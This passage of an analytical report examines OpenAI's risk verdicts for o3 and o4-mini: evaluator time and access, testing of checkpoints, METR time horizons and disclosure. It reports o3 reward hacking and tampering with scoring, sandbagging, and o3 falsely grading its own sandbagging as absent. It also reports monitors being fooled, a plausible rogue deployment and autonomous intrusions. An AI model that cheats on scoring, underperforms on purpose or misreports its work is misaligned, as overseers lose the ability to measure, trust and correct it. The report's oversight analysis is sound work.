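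METR's side of the discussion put little weight on the difference because the RE-Bench average covered only five tasks, while the horizon came from a suite of almost 200. o3 and o4-mini had also solved some tasks longer than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored almost nothing, including some longer than four hours that no earlier model METR tested had solved. That would be odd if the models had hit a limit. A METR researcher guessed that the models' training had resembled the general suite more than RE-Bench.

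The sample is too small to conclude that o3 was either good or bad at research engineering. If the guess about training is right, o3's time horizon overstated its usefulness to AI researchers, which would support OpenAI's determination.

### What do the figures from 2026 add?

Models' time horizons have since grown much longer. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about eight to eleven times o3's, depending on the estimate used for o3. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

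In April 2025, a METR researcher guessed that time horizons on well-defined tasks would double every three to four months, while ability on more realistic tasks would keep doubling every seven. The first half of that guess fits METR's revised estimates from January 2026, which showed horizons doubling about every 89 days since 2024. The second half is harder to check, but there is clearly still a gap between the two kinds of task. METR's update included tasks that require judgement, and in one of them models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

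OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own work. This factor is uncertain because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks, and because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent.

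If far stronger models still failed at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in real research, o3 would have done much worse on them. OpenAI's claim that good scores on tidy tasks did not carry over to research had little support in April 2025, but it now looks right.

Data on use are stronger evidence still, because they concern the organisation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows that the median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, more than eight months after o3's release, when OpenAI already had better models. Agents' total running time did not exceed the research organisation's human working hours until June 2026. These figures don't count ordinary chats, in which o3 may have helped researchers a lot. Even so, it is hard to believe that o3 was as useful as an extra engineer for every researcher if most of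 them were still making little use of its successors as agents.

### What would measure the threshold directly?

The most direct test would be an experiment at OpenAI. Researchers could list their upcoming tasks, and OpenAI could randomly select the tasks on which they may use the new model, limiting them to 2024 tools on the rest. It would then compare how long the tasks took and how good the results were. To compare the model's effect with the threshold, OpenAI would also need an estimate of how much a human assistant adds, perhaps from projects that gained or lost an engineer.

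Such a trial would still miss part of the effect. Faster coding helps less if teams then have to wait for shared computing power, and one good idea can advance research more than many quick fixes. OpenAI could measure some of these effects by giving the model to a few teams at a time and comparing their progress over several months, but with so few teams, chance differences would be large. It would also have to delay the tool for some of its own researchers, which a company competing with other labs has little incentive to do. However, a small trial of individual tasks was feasible in April 2025 and would have tested the threshold more directly than a set of interview questions.

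No developer appears to have published a controlled comparison of its own researchers' output with and without a particular model. METR (2026) lists two related pieces of work in its February progress report, an update on how much AI speeds up software developers and an exploratory attempt to use transcripts of coding agents to estimate the time saved. The second method would suit AI companies, which already have the transcripts.

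In September 2026, OpenAI published a set of partial measures, which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers were writing code faster, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not have caused the rise in experiments. It also expected overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the hardest tasks to automate become the bottleneck. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

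METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring a whole organisation, though that organisation is a rival of OpenAI. It drew on staff interviews and internal data about training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. That may be a larger effect than OpenAI's High threshold describes, since giving every researcher an assistant would at best double the labour and would add no computing power.

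METR compared two periods, so it had to judge how much of the change came from AI rather than from other causes, such as more computing power. Outsiders can check little of that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

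## How much time and access did outside evaluators have?

Five outside organisations received o3 and o4-mini before the public did. METR tested how well the models could work on their own, and Pattern Labs tested their hacking. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build and use them, looked for deception and sabotage. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute ran tests of their own. In its system card, OpenAI disclosed the following about each of them:

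| Evaluator | Subject | Versions | Time | Internal information shared | Results in the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous work | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days | Some of OpenAI's own test results, with help in interpreting METR's | Summary |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and sabotage | Not specified | Not given | None mentioned | Summary and charts, without details of the strategic deception tests |
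| Pattern Labs | Hacking | Not specified | Not given | None mentioned | Summary with scores |
| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological abilities | Received early checkpoints and launch candidates | Not given | None mentioned | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities | The same, plus an early version of the safeguards | Not given | None mentioned | None |

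METR and Pattern Labs also published their own accounts of their testing. In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint technical report on an earlier model, OpenAI's o1, with their methods, results and suggestions for further work. For o3, the system card lists only the subjects the two institutes tested.

This gap affects biology most. None of the three private evaluators tested the models on biology, so the institutes were the only outside organisations named in the card that could have checked OpenAI's biology results. OpenAI also believed its models were closest to the High threshold in biology.

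Apollo's work shows signs of haste or technical trouble. It planned up to five attempts at each of its sabotage tests and reported the best score, but some models got fewer attempts at some tests, occasionally only one, and Apollo obtained no o3 results for certain tests. It attributed these gaps to "operational constraints" without saying whether time was one of them. A best score, like pass@k, tends to be lower with fewer attempts, and Apollo called its assessment a conservative lower bound. Its scheming tests were more thorough, with at least 100 runs of each test per model.

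### Did METR have 15 days or three weeks?

OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work spanned 15 days. METR's own report gave the time as "only three weeks", according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of testing periods that the blogger miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and only partly checked. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15, but neither organisation confirmed this. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR may have included time spent on analysis or writing.

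OpenAI's statements about the versions also seem to conflict. It wrote that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". Both can be true if METR received the launch candidates too late to repeat its tests, or chose to spend its time on the versions it already had. METR's published scores therefore describe models that OpenAI was still changing. The card does not say when anyone received a launch candidate, so readers can't tell whether evaluators had enough time to test one before release.

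### What did METR object to?

METR published its results on the day of the release and called the evaluation preliminary. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more effort to elicit the model's abilities. The article also quotes METR's view that testing a model's capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

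More time would have addressed the first reservation but not the second. In its summary of METR's report, OpenAI explained that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. Stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

A test before release can also come too late because a company's own staff may use a model for weeks before the public gets it, and the model can do harm during that time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

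METR complained that the evidence behind OpenAI's verdict was weaker than it should have been. It did not dispute the verdict or think its own results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

### How can a short test make a model look weaker?

An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, and evaluators need time to fit the scaffold to a new model. METR saw how much this could matter when it tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR had two weeks with an early version, from 26 August to 9 September 2024, and six days with o1-preview itself, which it received on 3 September.

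With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It planned well and wrote good code in a single attempt, but it struggled to use tools and respond to the results. METR then adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The adapted agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so they had not simply made the tasks easier.

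A METR researcher later described this as a few days' work. If METR had stopped after the first round of tests, it would have reported that the agent was weak. METR concluded that it could not set a confident upper limit on what o1-preview could do, because a little work had raised the score so much and most of the remaining failures seemed fixable.

Small faults in a scaffold have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a task takes 20 steps and that the model chooses correctly at 98% of them. Suppose also that 5% of its commands fail because it writes them in a format the scaffold does not accept, and that any error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

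(0.98 × 0.95)^20 ≈ 24%

If the evaluator fixes the format problem, the chance rises to 0.98^20, or about 67%, with no change in the model. Real agents recover from some errors, so the effect is usually smaller. Finding such a fault takes time because someone has to read the records of failed attempts and work out whether the model or the software caused them. The METR researcher estimated that, with earlier models, small changes could fix about half of the failures METR had classed as spurious.

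A short deadline also means that evaluators can make fewer attempts, so they are more likely to miss something a model does only occasionally. If the company sends a new checkpoint halfway through, they must start again or report on the old one. Problems with the speed of METR's access to o1-preview meant that it could compare the model only imprecisely with others on AI research tasks.

Nobody knows how much higher o3 would have scored with more work. METR later estimated a longer time horizon for o3, but the increase came with a larger set of tasks, not more effort to bring out what o3 could do. For AI self-improvement, the margin was probably wide enough anyway, since even double the measured horizon would be only three hours. The margin in cybersecurity is harder to judge, because o3 might have solved some of the Pattern Labs challenges it failed if it had used a better scaffold, and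 OpenAI did not say how long Pattern Labs had to improve its scaffold.

A company can partly make up for a short test by giving evaluators access that ordinary users lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model or permission to fine-tune it. They may then find in a week what would take users months. OpenAI used helpful-only models in its own tests of o3 but did not mention giving them to outsiders.

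### Did OpenAI cut testing from months to days?

Five days before the release, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were worried about the pace. Its main claims came from unnamed sources. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models, and that the work had become less thorough, with fewer resources. Some testers had less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester who called the approach "reckless" and thought that OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

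According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper contrasted the days of testing for o3 with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. An anonymous person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the process, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. If that is accurate, it is the best argument in the report for longer testing, because a test lasting days would have missed those capabilities.

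Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also cited the efficiency of automated tests. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson referred the newsletter to the new Preparedness Framework.

Automation answers only part of the criticism. It lets OpenAI run its standard tests quickly on every new version, but it does not give an outside group time to adapt a scaffold or design a new test. In the framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only where "available and feasible" and sets no minimum period, so even two days would comply.

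Some of the anonymous claims fit what OpenAI and METR have published. METR had six days with o1-preview and says it received GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. METR's testing period for o3 was about twice as long as either of those. It is the only o3 testing period on record, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that other testers had less than a week.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less convincing. In August 2022, about seven months before launch, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access. Red-teamers tested changing versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. These figures cover whole testing campaigns, while METR's 15 days cover one group's work. OpenAI did not publish the length of the whole campaign for o3, which a fair comparison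 would need.

### Does it matter if outsiders test a checkpoint?

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff, also anonymous, told the newspaper that testing checkpoints instead of the released models was bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI's results for o1-preview show that "nearly identical" versions can differ in a dangerous skill. A near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2.5% of professional-level ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither solved any at college level. OpenAI called the improvement "nontrivial" but kept the model's cybersecurity rating at low.

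The criticism applies more to METR's results than to OpenAI's automated tests of o3 and o4-mini, because OpenAI repeated its tests on the launch candidates. It may also apply to the results from Apollo and Pattern Labs, but OpenAI did not specify in the card which versions produced their scores. OpenAI could have shown how much the models changed after METR's work by publishing its own scores for the checkpoint METR tested next to those for the launch candidate.

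### How much time do evaluators usually get?

The figures below show testing periods for other models, as context for METR's three weeks. They come from miclchen's list, except those for o1-preview, which come from OpenAI. They are not strictly comparable, because some measure how long the evaluators worked and others measure how long they had access.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
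| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days, after 8 days with an early version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
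| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

By these standards, METR had a fairly long time with o3. But many companies never disclose how long outside evaluators had, so the list may not represent the industry. The list also shows no steady trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew until GPT-5 and then fell slightly, and some of the shortest periods are recent ones at Anthropic.

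A more useful standard is how long the work takes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which came out three months after o3, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most methods of evaluating serious risks. If OpenAI's 15 days were working days, METR had three quarters of that time. Only METR's access to GPT-5 might have met the 20-day standard, and it isn't clear whether that access lasted until release.

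An evaluator with too little time may decline to give a verdict. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because it decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop. Despite its missing results for o3, Apollo still concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming.

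According to Axios, some evaluators complained in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, while computing power was getting more expensive and models were becoming harder to measure.

METR can also test a model after its release, when there is no deadline. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* records that it has done this with the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. But an evaluator working this way has only the access any customer has, and people may already be using the model by the time the evaluator finds something dangerous.

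### How did access change after April 2025?

For later OpenAI models, the main improvement was that METR had access to more information. METR had looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, where such behaviour might not show. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it could use an AI system to search the model's reasoning for such signs, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

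A checklist saves time because the company already knows things that outside evaluators would need weeks to infer, if they could infer them at all, but the evaluators have to rely on the company's answers.

By June 2026, access had widened further. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire. Each of these addresses a weakness in the o3 evaluation. METR no longer had to rely on an earlier checkpoint, and it could use OpenAI's guide to avoid some of the scaffold problems that had held back o1-preview.

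Even with better access, METR could not get a reliable score for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR still judged that the model was below the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because OpenAI had shared internal results from other tests.

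OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch, and that it was starting the release with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. A staged release like this could give evaluators more time before a model reaches everyone.

### Can METR publish what it finds?

More access to confidential information can leave an evaluator less free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions after their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust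 formal oversight.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. It still depends on their goodwill, since any of them could stop cooperating.

METR negotiated more freedom for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. None of the four had the right to approve the report. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make the deployment highly robust against attempts to stop it.

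The companies still kept considerable control. Any of them could have left the project without METR announcing it, and each could redact information about itself. METR reported a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. In some cases, it left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main findings.

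METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than tests of one model at its release, at least for risks from misalignment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that the wider access let it put limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. In related work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled parts of it with modest effort. METR could not have learned this by sending questions to a model over the internet, no matter how much time it had.

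Regular assessments also don't depend on model release schedules, which METR complained about with o3. But METR designed this assessment to study what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them. It did not cover what a member of the public might do with a released model, such as getting help with a biological weapon. For that risk, outsiders still need time with each new model before its release, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

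## Could cheating or deliberate underperformance have hidden a higher capability?

OpenAI treated low scores as evidence that o3 and o4-mini could do no better. That inference fails if a model was able to do a task but cheated or deliberately underperformed instead. More testing time helps only if the model is trying to do the task.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. If nobody notices, the model looks more capable than it is, which doesn't undermine a "below High" verdict. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers the score and could make a High model look below High. Reward hacking can also hide ability if an evaluator catches it and counts the attempt as a failure, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating.

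### How does cheating affect a score?

Suppose that a model cheats successfully on a share h of its attempts, and that without cheating it would succeed at a share p of them. If it cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot do, its score depends on how the evaluator treats the cheating:

- Counted as success: h + (1 − h) × p
- Counted as failure: (1 − h) × p
- Discarded: p

With p at 50% and h at 21%, the three scores are about 60%, 40% and 50%.

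Discarding attempts in which a model cheated can make its score too high, because the model may cheat mainly on tasks it cannot do. In that case, counting those attempts as failures is about right. Discarding attempts can also leave too little data. When METR discarded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 2026, it had no results left for several of its most informative long tasks. Its estimate of the model's time horizon became 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

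Because METR counted o3's successful cheating as failure, its published results may understate what the model could have done honestly.

### How often did o3 cheat?

The published rates range from under 1% to 100% because they cover different sets of tasks. Two come from OpenAI's system card and two from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which followed in June 2025. HCAST is METR's large suite of software tasks, while RE-Bench consists of machine-learning problems.

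| Tasks | How often METR found reward hacking by o3 |
|---|---|
| All task attempts | About 1% |
| HCAST | 0.7% of runs |
| One RE-Bench task | Successful tampering in 5 of 24 runs |
| Another RE-Bench task | Every run |

METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which implies a rate of at least 30% on RE-Bench. The overall rate was near 1% because RE-Bench made up only a small part of the attempts. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to get around and may have prompted the model to try. METR also suggested that the tasks' difficulty or the different scaffold might explain the gap. METR's June figures are for an earlier version of o3, but it saw similar results with the released version.

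METR may have missed some cases of cheating. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and read those runs by hand. Looking for high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had another AI model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older model, the AI monitor caught two of the three cases that the search for high scores had found. If the monitor also missed a third of o3's cases on HCAST, the true rate of cheating there was about 1%. Three cases are too few to correct the rate reliably, but even a much larger correction would leave it low.

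Misunderstanding does not explain all of this behaviour. After o3 had planned one such hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on a task where it often cheated. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one person who had done anything similar on its tasks, although it paid people more for better scores.

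This is a problem for elicitation as well as honesty. If a model doesn't work on the task when told to, testers may never see its best honest attempt.

### Could the cheating have changed the verdicts?

Cheating or deliberate underperformance probably could not have hidden a higher capability. Counting hacks as successes instead of failures raises an average score by the share of runs that were hacked, so a 1% hacking rate adds one percentage point. A time horizon is more sensitive, because a few hacks on long tasks can shift the curve used to estimate it. In November 2025, METR marked 14 of 385 runs by a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as failures because of reward hacking, which reduced the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If o3's horizon had fallen by the same proportion, crediting its hacks would raise it from 90 minutes to just over two hours, still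 far below the length of a research engineer's usual projects.

OpenAI's own coding evaluations gave the models fewer chances to cheat, because three of them graded code with hidden tests. OpenAI did not report how often the models tried to cheat on its evaluations, but any successful cheating it missed would have raised their scores, so the models would have been further below the High threshold than they appeared.

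Tampering with a test shows some cybersecurity skill, since the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a program. But o3 had direct access to the scoring program, which had no defences, so tampering with it was much easier than breaking into the practice networks on which o3 failed.

### Was there evidence of sandbagging?

METR saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but warned that it "wouldn't necessarily be detectable there". A model can give a wrong answer on purpose without saying so. OpenAI wrote that reliable detection would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning. OpenAI could read that reasoning, but did not report searching it for sandbagging in the tests behind its risk determinations.

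Apollo Research found that o3 sometimes underperformed on a sandbagging test even when its prompt gave it no goal. Apollo still thought it unlikely that o3 or o4-mini would cause catastrophic harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of their developers or users.

According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company added sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 as part of its work on scheming. The framework's listed response is to use a better test method or a cautious upper estimate, but the system card does not mention doing either.

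The framework calls this only a "potential response", and OpenAI had a reasonable case for not applying it. In its test, Apollo told the model that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as losing capabilities. An ordinary question about a laboratory protocol gives a model no such reason to fail. But OpenAI did not make this argument in the card, so readers cannot tell whether the SAG considered it.

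A rough upper bound would have been easy to calculate. If a model deliberately fails a share s of the questions it could answer, its real success rate is its score divided by 1 − s. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples on the sandbagging test without a goal. Applying that rate to other tests is speculative, but it gives an idea of the possible size of the error:

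- **AI self-improvement:** o3's 44% on OpenAI's pull requests would become about 49%, which would hardly affect the verdict.
- **Cybersecurity:** The hacking scores would barely change, because OpenAI gave the models 12 attempts at each challenge. A model that held back only one time in ten would almost never do so on all 12.
- **Biology:** On the ProtocolQA test of laboratory troubleshooting, any score above about 48% would rise past the scientists' consensus of 54%. The best version of o3 scored somewhere between 42% and 54%.

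The adjustment therefore mattered most in biology, where OpenAI already considered its models on the cusp of the High threshold. But the calculation assumes that a model sandbags only occasionally. A model that failed the most dangerous questions every time could hide much more capability, and extra attempts would not reveal it.

### Do the scores look like those of a model holding back?

Part of OpenAI's defence is that it also tested helpful-only versions, so refusals did not hide what the models could do, but removing refusals does not guarantee full effort. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from Apollo Research, compares how often models secretly deceived people across 24 test environments. GPT-5 did so 2.5% of the time, o3 5.1%, and a helpful-only version of GPT-5 28.4%. Apollo gave no figure for a helpful-only o3. The tests covered many kinds of deception and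 often gave the model a reason to deceive, so the figures don't measure how often a helpful-only model deliberately underperforms on a biology test. They suggest, though, that training a model to comply can make it less honest.

The pattern of o3's scores is better evidence. A model trying to look harmless should have done badly on the virology questions, yet o3 beat the average human expert. It also completed the attack on the simulated retailer fairly reliably once OpenAI supplied part of the code. One of its weaker results was in reproducing published machine-learning papers, where it had no evident reason to hold back. METR also found that o3 could work on its own for longer than expected from earlier trends, which would be surprising if the model were hiding much of that ability.

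o3 scored lower than the older o1 at reproducing papers, which could be a sign of deliberate underperformance. But a greater tendency to scheme is a poor explanation for the lower score, because o1 showed more scheming than o3 in Apollo's tests.

None of this rules out selective, well-hidden underperformance. But the model would have had to show a great deal of worrying ability while concealing just enough to stay below High, without information about where OpenAI had set its thresholds.

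### What did the models' reasoning later reveal?

In a pilot that METR described in June 2025, OpenAI let METR see some of o3's private reasoning. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. The classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. The private reasoning also closely matched o3's visible output, so that output had been a fairly good guide to reward hacking. This is less reassuring about sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperforms may also leave that out of its visible output.

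Apollo Research received limited access to the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a joint project with OpenAI. Its paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.3% of samples, and o4-mini in 0.9%. In one test, o3 had to grade a record of its own sandbagging after being told that OpenAI would not deploy the model if anyone discovered the sandbagging. In rare cases, o3 accepted an assurance that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately reported that no sandbagging had occurred.

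Apollo found no evidence that the models were actively pursuing long-term misaligned goals. Their covert behaviour was mostly a reaction to the test situation. The models' reasoning was hard to interpret because it contained odd terms and could run for many pages without reaching a clear conclusion.

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI followed o3 through part of its training and found that the rate of misaligned actions on the sandbagging test rose from 1.7% near the end of a stage devoted to improving the model's abilities, before any safety training, to 10.8% in the released model. OpenAI concluded that o3 took these actions at least partly because of the consequences for deployment or for its abilities.

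Confusion is another possible explanation. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues point out in *Why Did My Model Do That?* that a model that does something suspicious may be scheming, or it may have misunderstood the task. o3 might have believed that the user wanted it to pass the deployment test and given wrong answers to help. In a similar test, o3 stopped underperforming when researchers changed the materials to make the user's wishes clearer. However, OpenAI found that the behaviour persisted under many other changes to its own test. The motive matters for predicting when o3 would sandbag again, but less for interpreting a score, because a model that fails through confusion also appears less capable than it is.

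The same study also found that, during the training stage OpenAI examined, o3's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment increasingly often in alignment tests, but never in capability tests. This bears more directly on the April tests that informed the SAG, because it makes it less likely that o3 was trying to manage its image in them. But the capability tests in the study were hard engineering tasks, so the finding supports the verdict on AI self-improvement more than the one on biology. o3 also reasoned increasingly often about grading and oversight in general, including on capability tests, and a model could sandbag because of grading or oversight without thinking about alignment.

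METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows one way OpenAI could have checked o3 for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, using an AI monitor and human reviewers. The monitor, which had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier trial, flagged seven runs, and the reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. OpenAI also told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR thought significant sandbagging unlikely but called its evidence weak, partly because it had seen the reasoning for only a small sample of runs. OpenAI would not have had that limitation with o3, because it could read the model's reasoning in all of its own tests.

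## Does the published reasoning support the verdicts?

Version 2 of the framework commits OpenAI to publish certain information about its testing and decision for each major release, including any decisive context. The table compares this rule with what OpenAI published about o3 and o4-mini. It also covers some items that the rule does not name but outsiders would need in order to check the verdicts.

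| Material | Does the rule cover it? | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Yes | Most of it, including the tests and the outside evaluators |
| Evaluations for each Tracked Category | Yes | Four for biology, two for cybersecurity and five for self-improvement; none for chemistry |
| Reasoning for the decision | Yes | A few sentences each for cybersecurity and self-improvement; no reason for biology |
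| Indicative thresholds | Not by name | None |
| Deep dives | Only as part of the scope of testing | None described as such |
| Capabilities Report | No | Nothing beyond the results in the system card |
| The SAG's deliberation | No, though OpenAI promises to keep an internal record | Only the outcome |
| Safeguards | Only for models above High | A short description |

The framework lists assessments by outside evaluators as an example of a deep dive, so the work by METR and Pattern Labs might count as one, but OpenAI did not describe it that way.

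OpenAI mostly followed the rule, partly because the rule does not specify how much reasoning is enough. For cybersecurity, it cited the models' failures on hard hacking challenges and practice networks, and for self-improvement, their poor results on open-ended work. The exception is biology, where OpenAI's summary of the results gives no such reason. OpenAI said of novices, whom the High threshold concerns, only that its models were on the cusp of helping them.

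OpenAI also wrote in the card that it compares hacking scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". The framework contains only verbal definitions, so OpenAI was presumably referring to its unpublished indicative thresholds, which readers had to guess. In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025), Mowshowitz reviewed the card with help from o3, which gave him a precise cutoff for biology: an average above 50% on prompts rated by experts. Version 2 of the framework contains no such figure, but Mowshowitz used it to judge how close o3 had come.

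### How does the card compare with other companies' reports?

OpenAI's system card was fairly detailed by the standards of spring 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three companies' reports against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test. They discussed their scores as a group and invited the companies to object. OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA, the test on faulty laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its account of the long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. For the best-documented test in each of the other two reports, the counts were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

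None of the three companies stated what results would have changed its conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether any score would have led OpenAI to rate o3 High.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for publishing its card on time, when Google still had none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for including so much data and outside testing. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, were less impressed. They counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini, and found that OpenAI's biology section was much shorter than the ones for o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI was therefore publishing less about biology as its models approached the threshold.

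### What is the argument, step by step?

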